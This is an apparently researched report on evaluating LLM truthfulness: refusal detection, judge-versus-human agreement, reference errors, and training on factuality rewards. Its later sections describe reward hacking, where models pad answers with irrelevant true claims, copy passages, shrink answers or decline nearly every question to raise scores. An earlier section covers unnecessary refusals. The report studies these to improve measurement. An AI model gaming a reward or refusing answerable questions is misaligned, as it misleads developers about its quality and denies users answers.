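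The simple system declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered. In 25 of its 55 unnecessary refusals over the three runs, it had retrieved at least one passage with relevant evidence. These cases are about as close as we can get to observing a model decline questions it could have answered, although it had retrieved all the necessary passages in only one refusal per run. Khoeurn and colleagues suspect that the instruction to answer only from the retrieved text was too strict.

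The number of unanswerable questions in a test also affects the comparison. A judge model graded correctness from 0 to 2 and could give full marks for a clean refusal when there was no answer. MARO led the simple system by 0.141 on the 90 answerable questions but by only 0.060 on all 100, which implies that it trailed by about 0.67 on the 10 unanswerable ones. If about 17% of the questions had been unanswerable instead of 10%, the two systems would have tied. The average from a test with few unanswerable questions is therefore a poor guide for a developer who expects users to ask many.

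### Detecting refusals

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for key phrases. Yang and colleagues look for expressions like "I'm not able to" and "I'm not familiar with". Khoeurn and colleagues look for the Korean for "cannot be confirmed" and count a response that contains it as a clean refusal if the response is shorter than 400 characters. They count longer responses with this phrase as hedges, along with responses that contain one of seven other phrases indicating missing information.

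They also had a judge model decide whether each response had declined. On 80 human ratings of responses to unanswerable questions, the judge matched the human verdict 45 times (56%) and the key phrases matched it 67 times. The judge did little better than chance, and the researchers dropped its verdicts.

This doesn't show that key phrases are better in general. The instructions for the simple system told it to reply with the exact phrase the search looks for, and two versions of MARO insert a fixed refusal when a check fails. Refusals that models phrase in their own words would be harder to catch. The study also used only one judge model, and another might have done better. No human checked the boundary between hedges and answers, so the 67 matches support only the counts of clean refusals.

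Length is also an unreliable way to tell full refusals from partial ones. If answer F ended with "the others cannot be confirmed", it would count as a clean refusal because it is short, even though it names two countries. Extracting the claims first, as VeriScore does, might be more reliable. A response that declines to answer would then count as a full refusal if it makes no claims about the question, and as a partial refusal if it makes any. This would take more work than a phrase search, but little extra work for a benchmark that already extracts claims.

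### Refusing for reasons other than ignorance

A model may also decline because its developer has instructed it not to discuss a subject, or because a filter blocks the question before it reaches the model. Phrases like "I'm not able to" occur in all of these cases. A score that treats every refusal as an admission of lacking the answer will therefore credit a model for acknowledging its limits when it was only following a rule. On AA-Omniscience, for example, a response with no answer would presumably count as not attempted whatever the reason, and so would result in a lower hallucination rate than a wrong answer.

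Separating policy refusals from other refusals matters most in subjects like medicine and chemistry, where policy refusals are common and wrong answers are dangerous. If a model declines 30 of 100 questions about poisons because of a rule, a toxicologist can learn little from its hallucination rate on that subject about how it would behave without the rule.

Some refusals give a reason, so a grader can record "does not know", "not allowed" and "not in the documents" as separate outcomes. The reason may be false, since a model trained to avoid a subject could respond "I don't know" to a question it can answer. When a refusal gives no reason, a researcher can ask for the same fact in a harmless setting. For example, a model that refuses to list which household chemicals form a toxic gas may explain which ones to store apart. If it does, it had the information and refused because of a policy.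 If it refuses again, the cause is still unclear, because the policy may cover both questions.

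## Do the scores agree with what people judge to be true or hallucinated?

Most of the scores described so far come from programs and judge models, so they are useful only if people who check the same answers reach similar verdicts. A scoring method can agree with people on single items or claims, on the score of a whole answer, or on which of two models is better. One kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. A method that makes random mistakes on claims can still rank models correctly, because the mistakes average out over thousands of claims. But even a method that is right on 95% of claims can rank two models wrongly if most of its mistakes are about one model's claims.

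For single verdicts, researchers usually report the share on which two graders agree, together with *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far that agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If 90% of the claims in a text are true, someone who marks every claim as true without reading it agrees with an expert 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

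For scores, researchers report a correlation, which shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. A constant bias doesn't affect it, so if a judge model scores every answer exactly 0.2 lower than a person would, the correlation is still 1.

### Items on a list

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested all three kinds of agreement for ListQA. Human graders labelled 3,313 items in 571 lists that three models wrote in answer to about 200 questions.

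| Model | Average F1, human graders | Average F1, judge model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.974 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.951 |

On single items, the judge model agreed with the human graders 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa is more informative here because most items were wrong, so a grader who rejected everything would also have had fairly high agreement. A simple rule that accepts an item if its words overlap enough with the reference reached 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.74, so the judge model was only modestly better.

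Each list got one F1 score from a person and one from a judge model, and the correlation between the two was 0.965 over all three models. Some of this agreement was probably easy to get, because many lists in this benchmark contain nothing correct and both will give those a zero.

All three averages are 1.4 to 2.8 points out of 100 lower with the judge model than with human graders. The judge model's average was about 5 points too low for places of interest and very slightly too high for lifestyle questions. It was 4% too low on questions that ask only for names and 14% too low on multi-part questions, so the judge model's results somewhat overstate how much harder multi-part questions are.

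Both sets of scores put the three models in the same order. This is weak evidence, since the orders would match by chance one time in six, and Qwen was far behind the other two. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.5 points, the reverse of their order in the human sample. The sample had 200 lists from GPT-5.4 and 180 from Claude, so the reversal may come from the choice of questions, but the lead is also no larger than the judge model's bias.

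It is also about as large as the effect of changing the judge. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Qwen 3.5 27B as the judge, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 36.2. Running the same judge five times changed scores by less than 0.2 points. This repeatability is useful for comparing models, but the judge could still make the same mistakes in every run.

The human graders followed the same criteria as the judge model, which compare an item with its counterpart on the reference list. The 0.965 agreement therefore shows only that the judge model matches names about as well as a person does. If the list omits a correct film, both will presumably mark that film as wrong.

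### Claims in prose

The most detailed recent check for prose is an audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues. Two team members labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they saw the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, and chose "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell". The audit counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

VeriScore agreed with each of the two annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. It matched one on 80% of claims and the other on 75%, while the annotators matched each other on 78% (kappa 0.50). Its agreement with their consensus was higher, at 84% (kappa 0.65), but the consensus covers only the 203 claims that both annotators labelled the same way, and those are presumably the easier ones. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

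Among claims with a consensus, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This makes sense because VeriScore needs to find only one supporting passage to accept a claim, but to reject one correctly, it has to be right that none of the search results supports it. A separate filter for irrelevant claims had the same weakness. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

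The audit used equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so 84% is not the agreement one should expect on ordinary text. But the two error rates can be used to correct a score. If VeriScore accepts a share $P$ of the claims, the share that people would accept is roughly

$$0.97P + 0.35(1-P) = 0.35 + 0.62P$$

| Text | VeriScore's precision | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies by the untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 57% |
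| Its answers to other requests for information | 62% | 73% |
| An imaginary, very accurate text | 90% | 91% |

These corrections are rough. The published percentages imply that the 65% is based on only about 80 claims, so its margin of error is about 10 points. The sample also contained more irrelevant claims than ordinary text would. Still, the bias seems large for inaccurate texts and small for accurate ones.

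The corrected scores are a linear function of the original scores, so the two correlate perfectly and rank the models in the same order, although a gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to about 6. This holds only if VeriScore has the same error rates for every model. Suppose it gives model X a precision of 40% and model Y 45%, but 35% of X's rejected claims are really supported and only 20% of Y's. The corrected scores are then 60% for X and 55% for Y, which reverses their ranking. This could happen if X writes more about obscure people, for whom good evidence is harder to recognise.

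In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, however, VeriScore passed half of the claims that people had labelled unsupported, whereas the audit's figures imply that it passed fewer than one in ten. The two studies used different texts and annotators, so a developer shouldn't carry over a correction from one study to another without checking a sample of the new text by hand.

The evidence a checker uses matters about as much as who does the checking. Amatya and colleagues compared web search with Wikipedia and found that the two sources led to the same verdict on 73% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies, slightly less than the agreement between two people looking at the same evidence.

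### When the human label is the wrong one

When a metric disagrees with human labels, the labels may be wrong. In 2024, SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with existing human labels for 16,011 facts from biographies, and the two matched 72% of the time. The developers then checked 100 of the disputed facts themselves and agreed with SAFE on 76 and with the human label on 19.

If this sample is typical, and if the labels were right wherever SAFE and the annotators agreed, SAFE was correct on about 93% of the facts and the human annotators on about 77%. The second assumption is generous, because the recheck did not look for mistakes that both had made. The researchers were also judging their own system. SAFE could search the web while the annotators worked from Wikipedia, so some disagreements came from different evidence rather than carelessness. Even so, the recheck is a good reason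 not to assume that every human label is correct.

### Why lists give closer agreement than prose

A list item is usually a name, which the grader compares with a name on the reference list. Everyone uses the same list, so nobody has to decide which source to trust or how much of the text makes up one claim. The grader's scores already correlated less with human scores on multi-part questions, where each item contains several details, than on questions that ask only for names (0.942 against 0.974).

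Judging prose requires several more decisions on which reasonable people differ. The evidence may confirm half of a claim and not mention the rest, or it may be about a different person with the same name. Some claims are too vague to settle. Both annotators in the VeriScore audit thought 24 of the 300 "claims" weren't claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and labelled them as supported.

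So part of the close agreement on lists comes from graders using the same list, whether or not that list is right. Two graders who use the same faulty list will agree with each other and make the same mistakes.

### References that reject correct answers

Measuring how often references are at fault requires checking answers against the facts, which Feng and colleagues did for short answers when they tested their grader, FactForm. They took 998 replies from EVOUNA, a collection of questions with reference answers and replies from five older systems. EVOUNA labels each reply correct or incorrect by whether it agrees with the references. For 400 of the replies, two annotators saw only the question and the reply, and looked up the facts themselves. Their kappa was 0.74, much higher than in the VeriScore audit, and a third person settled the 44 disagreements.

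By one estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks as incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. These rates are very close to those of VeriScore, though the methods have little in common. In both cases, a rejection is far less reliable than an acceptance. Reference answers go out of date, leave out valid alternatives, and don't cover every wording.

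The study also measured how much credit different graders gave to wrong answers and how much they withheld from correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Reference appears somewhere in the answer | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Judge model with references, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
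| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A judge model handles different wordings better than text matching does, but it can't make up for facts missing from the references. On 26 earlier answers that were wrongly rejected when checked against the references, judge models with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Judge models that also had facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave 0.65 to 0.78.

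Retrieved facts also introduce errors, and FactForm gave wrong answers more credit than the yes-or-no judge did. The yes-or-no judge was also more accurate than FactForm on answers that EVOUNA marks as correct. Feng and colleagues conclude that matching is hard to beat when the references are complete and current. A fixed list is therefore the better choice for a question like the one about Switzerland's neighbours, but probably not for a question about which drugs treat a disease.

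### How wrong labels reversed a choice

Mistaken rejections lower a score and can also lead developers to choose the wrong system. For example, developers who want a model to answer only when it is sufficiently confident need a *confidence rule*, which assigns each answer a probability of being correct. The simplest rule is to ask the model how sure it is and use the number it gives. Other rules adjust that number to fit a set of labelled answers.

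Developers often compare such rules by their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In one case from Feng and colleagues' study, the model answered correctly with a stated confidence of 1.00, which an adjusted rule lowered to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong because its wording differed from the reference.

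| Label | Squared error, stated confidence (1.00) | Squared error, adjusted rule (0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (human) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Wrong (exact match) | 1.00 | 0.52 |

With the right label, the stated confidence wins narrowly. With the wrong one, the adjusted rule wins by a wide margin. More generally, if two rules give an answer the probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, and the grader's score is $s$ when the true label is $Y$, the grading error shifts the difference between the rules' squared errors by

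$$-2\,(p_a - p_b)(s - Y)$$

A negative shift favours rule $a$. Every correct answer that the grader rejects favours the less confident rule, unless the two rules give the same probability, in which case the grading error does not affect the comparison. These effects add up because exact match almost always errs in the same direction.

Feng and colleagues tested this with 300 questions and two models. They chose the confidence rules using exact-match labels, then had people label a separate set of answers. People could judge 141 of these answers, and they marked 115 correct and 26 incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the incorrect ones, so the models' accuracy measured by exact match would be 48% instead of 82%.

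The chosen rules beat the stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored against the exact-match labels, but were worse by 0.103 when scored against the human labels. In practice, the rules were too cautious. If the system answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, they withhold about 57 more correct answers in every 100 and only about 8 more wrong ones.

The effect was much weaker when the experiment was repeated with 255 new questions. On the answers with human labels, the chosen rule was worse by only 0.017, which could be due to chance. It was clearly worse, by 0.051, only when abstentions counted as failures. The pilot therefore shows that bad labels can reverse a choice, but not how often this happens in practice.

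### What fact-checkers hold against an answer

All of these comparisons ask people to judge one item, claim or short answer at a time. Professional fact-checkers who judge whole answers take more into account. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in the UK, has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day since the summer of 2026. It applies the same editorial standards to the replies as to statements by public figures. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), its staff manually annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

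- *Factuality*: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- *Transparency*: whether the answer cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness*: whether the information is current.
- *Consistency*: whether the chatbot gives essentially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- *Civic responsibility*: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

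Factuality is close to what a precision score measures. Transparency gives credit for warnings like the one in answer F, which F1 ignores. Consistency can't be judged from a single answer, since a model that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may get a perfect score if it is tested on Monday.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The weaknesses were often errors of context. Some answers presented old information as current. Others gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and Full Fact counted the missing caveat as a fault. Similarly, an answer might say that patients pay a charge for NHS prescriptions, which is true in England but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. A claim checker that found an official page about England could mark that claim as supported.

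Experts also distinguish between minor and serious faults, and the share of answers reported as faulty depends heavily on whether minor ones count. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four chatbots answered questions about the news. According to MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time*, 81% of the answers contained errors, but only 45% had significant issues. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* describes a similar split in a study of health questions, where 30% of responses were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic, for a total of about half.

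These gradings show why an expert's overall verdict can differ from the share of false claims, since most claim-by-claim scores give every error the same weight. They don't show how closely the verdict follows that share.

Even a single claim can be rated on more than two levels. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rates political claims on a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted these ratings for more than 6,000 claims. A checker with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" couldn't reproduce the six ratings, however good its evidence.

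### Experts and readers

Most people who use a chatbot don't look anything up, so their impression of an answer may differ greatly from a fact-checker's verdict. Someone who doesn't know the map of Europe would see nothing wrong with answer C, which lists Slovenia among Switzerland's neighbours, because it is fluent and plausible and contains no sign of doubt.

The Scientific American essay *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* argues that this is a general problem. It uses the word "epistemia" for a situation in which an observer can't tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge, and readers accept plausible language as a substitute for truth. The essay doesn't measure how many errors readers miss. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint that research on model errors relies mostly on predictive metrics and pays too little attention to how errors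 affect human judgement. They study how errors go unnoticed by users or become acceptable to them.

A truthfulness score should agree with the judgment of an expert who looks up the facts, rather than with a reader's impression. A score that matched readers' impressions would not penalize false statements that sounded right, so developers who used it would have no reason to remove them. High user ratings are also poor evidence that an answer is true, because the same false statements can convince users.

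"Agreement with human experts" is also too vague by itself. The graders in the ListQA study compared items with a list, the annotators in the VeriScore audit read search results they were given, and those in the FactForm study looked up the facts without seeing the references. Only the FactForm method can reveal mistakes in the references, but it is also the slowest. A sensible compromise is to have people look up random samples of accepted and rejected claims, and to use the error rate in each group to correct the score.

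Readers are still the right people to ask whether an answer dealt with their question and which parts of it they would act on. A study could ask readers to mark those parts and then have experts check them. The readers' marks would provide the weights for a weighted precision score, and the experts would provide the verdicts. In medicine, experts should also help set the weights, because a patient may not realise that the sentence about alcohol matters most.

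## Does a higher score mean a more truthful model?

Some developers train models to raise their truthfulness scores. This makes flaws in a score more serious, because training reinforces any habit that raises the score, including habits that don't make answers more truthful.

### How a score becomes a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program gives each one a number, the *reward*. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses VeriScore to count the claims $C$ in an answer and the supported claims $S$ among them, and computes

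$$\text{reward} = \frac{S}{C+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the detail term and $W$, respectively. For an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30, the first term is 0.77. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, detail adds 0.03 and $W = 1$ adds 0.10, so most of the score comes from the first term.

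The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward and reports these averages over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

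The paper's main model, in the last row, gained 23.1 points in precision and made 23% more supported claims. The model trained with the reward for precision and detail scored higher on both measures, but it padded its answers with true general statements and got the lowest ratings from the judge model. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then added many correct facts about immigration law.

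### Five methods on the same tests

Amatya and colleagues checked whether such gains hold up by reproducing five training methods. FLAME and FactAlign train a model on answers that a program has scored in advance. FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH score new answers during training. FactGRPO comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions.

The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setup, and none fully reproduced its published results:

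| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Lead over standard training on biographies | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Judge prefers it to standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
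| FAITH | Average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

The FactAlign row makes the method look worse than it is, because the retraining left out part of the original data. The FactAlign paper had also found a small loss without that data. The released FactAlign model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 biographies and 253 other requests for information. The table shows precision on the two long-form tests, before and after a filter removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

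| Version | Claims per biography | Biographies | Filtered | Other requests | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

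Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, which was calculated from an average of about half a claim per biography. The other was in FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from the untrained model's 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and 17.0% with FAITH, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model.

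Whether a method scored answers in advance or during training made little difference. Most of the methods first train the model on example answers, and this stage had already set the length and format of its answers. The later stage changed precision by less than three points on the long-form tests.

### True but irrelevant claims

Padding an answer with true claims raises its precision without removing any errors, as in the Curie biography, so a reward based on precision encourages padding.

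When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. An answer about Suarez himself that scored 0.80 on precision would have received a total of only 0.90, even if the judge model had preferred it to the untrained model's answer. The model's answer came from a run that mistakenly omitted the relevance term, but a second run with the term gave nearly the same scores.

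Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and describe this as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. The reward does give credit for such claims, but the other versions that answered at length had them in 36% to 46% of their biographies. The study therefore doesn't show that training on this reward made biographies less relevant. On the other requests, the filter lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13, which is only weak evidence of an effect.

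Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that training a model to pad its answers can raise its score. They trained one version of Mistral 7B to state the obvious about a person and another to repeat easy facts. These versions scored 83% and 78% on FActScore, compared with 54% for the model's normal biographies. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 82% by stating the obvious.

To fix this, they drop any claim that another claim implies, and give little weight to claims that follow from truisms such as "this person exists". The normal biographies then scored 50%, the two padded versions 36% and 22%, and GPT-2 less than 1%. But facts about garden design are neither truisms nor repetitions, so catching them requires a separate relevance check.

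### Very short answers

FAITH's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 because the model copied the length of its training examples, which were short answers to quiz-like questions. Its biographies had the highest precision in the table above, but their recall was 0.02, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model. On the other requests, FAITH had the lowest precision because many of its answers were empty and counted as zero.

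A reward can also shorten answers without such examples. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. Copying sentences from the passages easily raises that share, so they also tried penalizing copying and, separately, drift from the original model.

| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Copied text | Questions declined |
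|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 39% | 6% |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 14 | 73% | 0% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3 | 60 | 39% | 15% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 12% | 65% |

All three kinds of training raised the reward, but none produced better answers. With the support reward alone, the model's exact-match score against reference answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions, and two thirds of its sentences added nothing to what the question already implied.

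### More refusals

Training can also raise a score by making a model decline more often. On 500 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL's released model got 5.7% of the questions it attempted right, up from 2.0% before training. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33, so it became more truthful in the narrow sense of making far fewer false statements, but its higher accuracy isn't evidence that it knew more.

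When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, the model ended up refusing to answer at least 97% of the training questions in four of their runs. A fifth run, which followed the published recipe more closely, ended with almost no refusals. Small changes in the training setup can therefore determine whether a model still answers questions.

A very small reward for refusing can cause this collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of 0.05 led a search agent, a model that looks things up before answering, to decline 99.9% of the time. This is surprising in terms of expected points alone, because if a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, the agent should answer whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right.

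*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation. Early in training, many groups of answers to the same question contain only wrong answers and refusals. A common algorithm called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers are wrong and earn 0, and the eighth is a refusal that earns $r$. The average is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is about $0.33r$, so the refusal's advantage is

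$$\frac{r - r/8}{0.33r} \approx 2.6$$

The size of $r$ cancels out, so a reward of 0.05 reinforces the refusal as strongly as a reward of 0.5 would. The model can learn to decline nearly every question before it has found the ones it could answer.

### How much the scoring choices matter

Amatya and colleagues also varied the scoring while keeping the answers the same:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
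| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on other requests |
| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Lower $K$ from 29 to 5 for biographies | The untrained model's F1@K rises from 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Use a different judge model | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |

The first two rows leave out FAITH, whose answers contain almost no claims. Among the other methods, training changed precision most for KnowRL, which lost 7 points on biographies. The scoring choices therefore changed the numbers at least as much as the training did. Claim extraction also varies between runs, which adds further noise.

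Switching from web search to Wikipedia changed the models' ranking as well as lowering every score by 20 points. The lower scores alone would not have affected comparisons between models. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, and for FactGRPO the difference was statistically significant. The choice of $K$ also affected comparisons. Adding one more model to the pool that determines $K$ raised it from 20 to 23 for biographies, and FactGRPO's gain in filtered F1@K was no longer significant.

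The same problem affects methods that change how a model picks its words without changing the model itself. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested a small trained add-on that seemed to gain 7.5 points on TruthfulQA. On the full benchmark with stricter controls, it scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model, a difference that could be due to chance. On a sample of 100 questions, the add-on's measured effect was +1 point with one judge model, −3 with the same judge and a different prompt, and −21 with a second judge.

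Sun attributes the original gain to training on questions from the test. This explanation is doubtful, because roughly the same amount of overlap between training and test questions lowered the score by 1.5 points in a separate experiment. The disagreement between the judges is reason enough not to trust a gain of a few points measured by a single judge.

### Small budgets and contrary results

The reproduction study does not show that the five methods can't work. In the common tests, Amatya and colleagues used a single model with 8 billion parameters, trained a small add-on instead of all its weights, and ran each method once. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number. More compute might have produced a real gain. The researchers also asked the teams behind all five methods about discrepancies between their papers and their released code, but only FAITH's team had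 replied, so some of the discrepancies remain unexplained.

Other work reports gains in both precision and recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* trained all the weights of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its reward combines a truthfulness score with a checklist of verified facts that the model had produced, before this training, in several attempts at the same question. For the 14-billion-parameter model, precision on LongFact rose from 68.5% to 70.4% and recall from 61% to 78%. With only the truthfulness score as the reward, precision on another benchmark rose from 44% to 72% but recall fell from 66% to 37%.

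Pham and colleagues also found a reward that worked better. It gives credit only for sentences the model wrote itself, that say more than the question does and that the passages support. Across 20 combinations of model and test set, the median error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the median number of those sentences that were supported rose by 46%. Two judge models rated the answers about as good as those of the untrained models.

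Even an all-or-nothing reward can reduce hallucination. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 if it contradicted none of the documents they had retrieved and 0 otherwise. This lowered Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate in long answers, the share of claims without support in the evidence, by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same. A reward based on VeriScore also lowered the rate, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. This stability was partly by design, because the researchers stopped training if any general benchmark score dropped by more than 10%.

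Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, got a worse result with a similar reward. Their reward was 1 only if the grader found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer. On Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 21% to 41%, but their coverage of a checklist of important points fell from 46% to 33%. A reward that also counted coverage and relevance raised the share meeting the standard to 27% and coverage to 50%.

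The difference between penalizing "contradicted" claims and penalizing "unsupported" ones may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Chen and colleagues don't penalize a true detail that the documents don't mention. Wang and colleagues can withhold the whole reward for such a detail, so the model's safest policy is to say less. This is only a plausible guess, because the studies also differed in their models and data.

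All of these gains were reported by the methods' own developers, as were the gains that Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* acknowledges that it had no human validation and that its model may have adapted to the quirks of VeriScore. The study reduced this risk by using different models to grade answers in training and in the final test, but both grading methods count supported claims in much the same way.

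### What to report

A single truthfulness score is not enough to judge whether training worked. A report should give at least precision and recall separately, the number of claims per answer, the share of refusals, and the evidence source. With these numbers, most of the problems above are easy to spot. Here are FAITH's biographies again:

| | Untrained | FAITH |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 35% | 37% |
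| Recall ($K = 20$) | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Claims per answer | 27.6 | 0.6 |
| Evidence | Ten web results per claim | Ten web results per claim |

The table should also show how the benchmark treats answers that make no claims. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting scores that take relevance into account, because readers couldn't tell from the numbers in this table if an answer was full of irrelevant facts, such as facts about garden design.

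Some of Sun's requirements are also useful when a gain is small. Developers should report the overlap between training and test questions, use judge models from more than one family, give confidence intervals, and show results separately for answers of similar length and for questions the model did not decline. They should also compare a new method with simple changes to the model's settings. In Sun's tests, making the model's word choice slightly more random raised its score on the full TruthfulQA by 1 point, more than the trained add-on did.
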